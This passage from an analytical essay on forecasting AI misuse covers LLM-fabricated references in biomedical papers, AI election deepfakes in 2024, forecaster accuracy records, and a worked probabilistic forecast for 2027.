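A forecaster therefore has to name an act and say whether intent matters. If it does, few cases will count, because someone has to establish intent, usually a university after a long inquiry. If it doesn't, the count will include careless authors. The Lancet audit took the second approach and counted invented references whether they came from paper mills, misconduct or uncritical use of AI, according to the passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Even a suspicious pattern can leave intent unclear. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit,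 told 林 about 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The same two authors kept appearing on them, and the papers had 15 invented references between them, in several unrelated fields. This suggests organised production, but two careless people using an LLM could also have produced those papers.

A forecast should use a measure that the misuse itself won't distort. Early in 2023 Gao suggested that journals screen submissions with a detector of AI text, which made sense while few honest authors used LLMs but not once most of them did. Authors also learned to delete "delve", and a paper mill that switches to an LLM no longer produces tortured phrases.

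The Lancet team searched for each suspicious reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and called it fabricated only if it was in none of them, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Google Scholar lists some cited works that don't exist, so the audit could miss the fakes that have spread furthest. One remedy is to check by hand a random sample of the references found only in Google Scholar.

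### The trend, the delay and the probability

Grimaldi and Ehrler's prediction that the problem "will likely get worse" had no baseline. A baseline needs a formula as well as the earlier years, because the same years can support different trends. Suppose investigators found 100 cases in one year and 150 in the next. If the count keeps rising by 50 a year, it will reach 300 three years later, but if it keeps rising by half each year, it will reach 506. A count of 400 would be well above the first trend and well below the second, so a forecaster who hasn't written down the formula could choose whichever trend supports the prediction.

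A forecaster needs a baseline from before ChatGPT, and some measures don't have one. The Lancet audit begins in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how common fabricated references were before then. Zhao and colleagues' data start in 2020, and they found that the share of references they couldn't match stayed fairly stable until late 2022.

Few of the early forecasters said when to check their predictions. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, Topaz told 林, and retraction of papers with machine-made text took another 545 days on average. A fake that a mill submits on 31 December 2027 could appear in July 2028 and reach the retraction records in January 2030. Waiting that long is rarely practical. It is easier to count only the cases found within a fixed time of publication, and to do the same for the earlier years.

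Publication delay also means that forecasters often rely on tests of old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested LLMs and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. When Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on newer models, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared and another 17 had weakened. A forecast based on Jack Wilkinson's reassuring verdict on the GPT datasets of 2023 therefore needed a date after which it would no longer apply.

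A forecast also needs a probability, but nearly all the early forecasters wrote "could" instead. A warning that AI will cause a flood of fakes needs two probabilities, one for the flood and one for AI being the main cause if the flood comes. If someone puts these at 70% and 60%, the whole claim is only 42% likely (0.7 × 0.6). Stating the two numbers separately lets a grader score the first even if nobody can ever settle the second.

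### Who decides

None of the 2022 and 2023 forecasters said who would judge their predictions, so both sides can claim success today, the alarmed by citing the health datasets and the sceptics by citing the retractions. A forecaster should name the dataset, the people who will analyse it, a deadline, and what happens if they never analyse it. The judge shouldn't profit from the answer, as a detection company or a publisher might.

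Forecasters also need a rule for grading a forecast when people act on its warning. Kendall and Teixeira da Silva included the condition "absent rigorous control measures", but didn't say how to grade their forecast if such measures were adopted. Two forecasts would have been better, one for the share of submissions that are fake and one for the share of published papers that are fake. If the share rises among submissions but not among published papers, the warning about misuse was right and the control measures worked.

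### Fears about the 2024 elections

Elections provide a test of whether these lessons apply outside science. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and warned that AI was amplifying false content that could destabilise societies. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had predicted the opposite. They argued that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution is the bottleneck. (Narayanan also took the continuity view of fake papers.)

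After the US election, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. It judged whether each of the 78 cases was meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

- Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. In 19 of 22 cases of campaigning, for example, candidates or supporters were apparently just improving their materials, such as by translating a speech.
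- Each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.
- "Cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down video that made Kamala Harris seem to slur her words, were far more common. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of them as AI-generated items in the US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

The best-known deepfake of the year was a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the magician who made it needed 20 minutes and $1. In the same article, Bruce Schneier of Harvard said that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

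The count has weaknesses, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan point out themselves. The database may have missed many cases. A German Marshall Fund list had 133, though it started in September 2023. Journalists can list only the AI content that somebody noticed, and a false post written by an LLM would be much harder to notice than a deepfake of a president. The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars hardly matters for one fake, but it would matter to someone who wanted thousands of them. Kapoor and Narayanan were also grading their own prediction. They initially wrote that most of the AI use was not deceptive and later corrected this to half.

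Critics have raised two other objections. The researcher Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been used "seemingly quite effectively" to stir up partisan hostility and reinforce misleading views of candidates. Such a deepfake can do harm even if nobody thinks it's real, so counting attempts to fool voters would miss it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the explanation that cost and distribution were the main limits on deepfakes. It argues that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because hidden fakes carried legal and reputational risks. If that's right, weaker legal or social penalties could bring more deepfakes even if distribution remained just as hard.

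The forecast of a wave of AI deception was still wrong, since both objections concern other harms or why the wave didn't come. But they show that the World Economic Forum's warning had the same faults as the warnings about fake papers. The Forum ranked a risk as severe without specifying which acts would count, how many there would be without AI, or who would check.

There was no clear surge of AI deception in elections, but the number of papers based on some public health datasets rose above its earlier trend. One likely reason is that partisans who already believe a story don't need a better fake of it, while researchers who want promotion keep needing new papers. The limits on misuse also differed. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that producing false content had never been the hard part of spreading it, but for someone with a public dataset and a template, writing the paper was much of the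 work. A forecaster should therefore ask what currently limits the misuse and whether AI removes that limit.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

Nobody seems to have published accuracy scores for forecasts of AI harms. The closest thing is a study of forecasts about AI progress and other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their scores on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

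On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

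A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to progress faster than it did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The institute notes that many of the questions favoured simple rules, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

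Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to how worried people were about long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmarks therefore doesn't prove good judgement about harm. Misuse depends on both what AI can do and what people choose to do with it.

More recent work at least gives numbers that someone could grade. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average estimate, not how accurate that estimate is. The experts also judged how severe each risk would be in two scenarios, business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations". A grader will first have to decide which scenario the world followed, and the phrase "absent rigorous control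 measures" creates the same difficulty.

### A forecast for 2027

The share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference is a good subject for a worked example, because the Lancet audit can be repeated. The forecast is:

"There is a 70% probability that between 0.2% and 1% of the papers published in 2027 in PubMed Central's Open Access subset will contain at least one fabricated reference."

The subset is the part of the PubMed literature that the audit covered, so the forecast doesn't extend to papers behind a paywall. The rules are as follows:

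- A reference counts if it carries a PubMed identifier and its title matches no existing publication, whatever the author intended.
- The deciding measure is a repeat of the audit with the same filters and databases, run on copies of the papers saved three months after publication.
- The same system must also run on papers from 2021 and 2022, to supply the missing baseline.
- Topaz's team decides, or an independent team using its software, in a result published by the end of 2028. If neither does so, the forecast is void.

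The range comes from extending the trend in several ways. In the Lancet audit, the share of affected papers rose sixfold from 2023 to 2025, and another sixfold rise would bring it to about 1.3% in 2027. But growth may have slowed. Healthcare Economist's *The rise in fabricated citations* (2026) quotes the letter as reporting 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. (The same passage gives the audit's total as 4,046 fabricated references, so the figure of 4,406 cited earlier transposes two digits.) At that slower pace, about 70% a year, the share would be roughly 0.8% in the middle of 2027. With no growth after early 2026, it would stay at 0.36%.

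Invented citations could also become less common, because the best recent models rarely produce them and journals have started to look for them. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, says its journals screen new submissions for references that no database can verify, and reject papers with inappropriate hallucinated citations even at a late stage. She adds that the tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic fakes.

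However, many authors use free or older models. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than earlier models, and newer models also cited more works per document. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but the first papers published in 2027 will mostly have been written by the middle of 2026, and some of their authors will have used models at least as old as GPT-5.1.

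| Share of 2027 papers with a fabricated reference | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.2% to 0.36% | 25% |
| 0.36% to 1% | 45% |
| Above 1% | 15% |

These probabilities are judgements, not model outputs. They imply a 60% chance that the share will be higher than in early 2026. Sampling error will hardly matter because the audit covered nearly 800,000 papers a year. Even at a share of 0.36%, it would find more than 2,800 affected papers, with a margin of error of about 4% of that count.

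Changes in the method are a much bigger danger. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. It can therefore catch an invented work only if the reference carries another work's identifier or one that leads nowhere. A change in how publishers attach identifiers would alter the result even if authors behaved as before. The higher rate in *Nature*'s sample suggests that including references without identifiers could by itself push the share above 1%.

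According to Practical Neurology, the team also measured how many of its flags were correct but not how many fakes it missed. An improved system would find more fakes, which would make the problem look worse even if it hadn't changed. Anyone who updates the system should therefore rerun it on the papers from 2025.

The share could also fall without any improvement in authors' habits. The letter recommends that journals verify references automatically at submission and screen papers they have already published. If large publishers verify references at submission, far fewer fake references would reach print even if authors submitted as many as before. Screening published papers could erase fakes before anyone counted them, but saved copies guard against this.

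The mix of journals could also change. Suppose a few large open-access publishers produce 20% of the papers and half of the affected ones. If PubMed Central stopped taking their journals, the share of affected papers would fall by 37.5%, even if people were no more careful than before. The repeat should therefore also report the result for journals in the subset in both 2025 and 2027.
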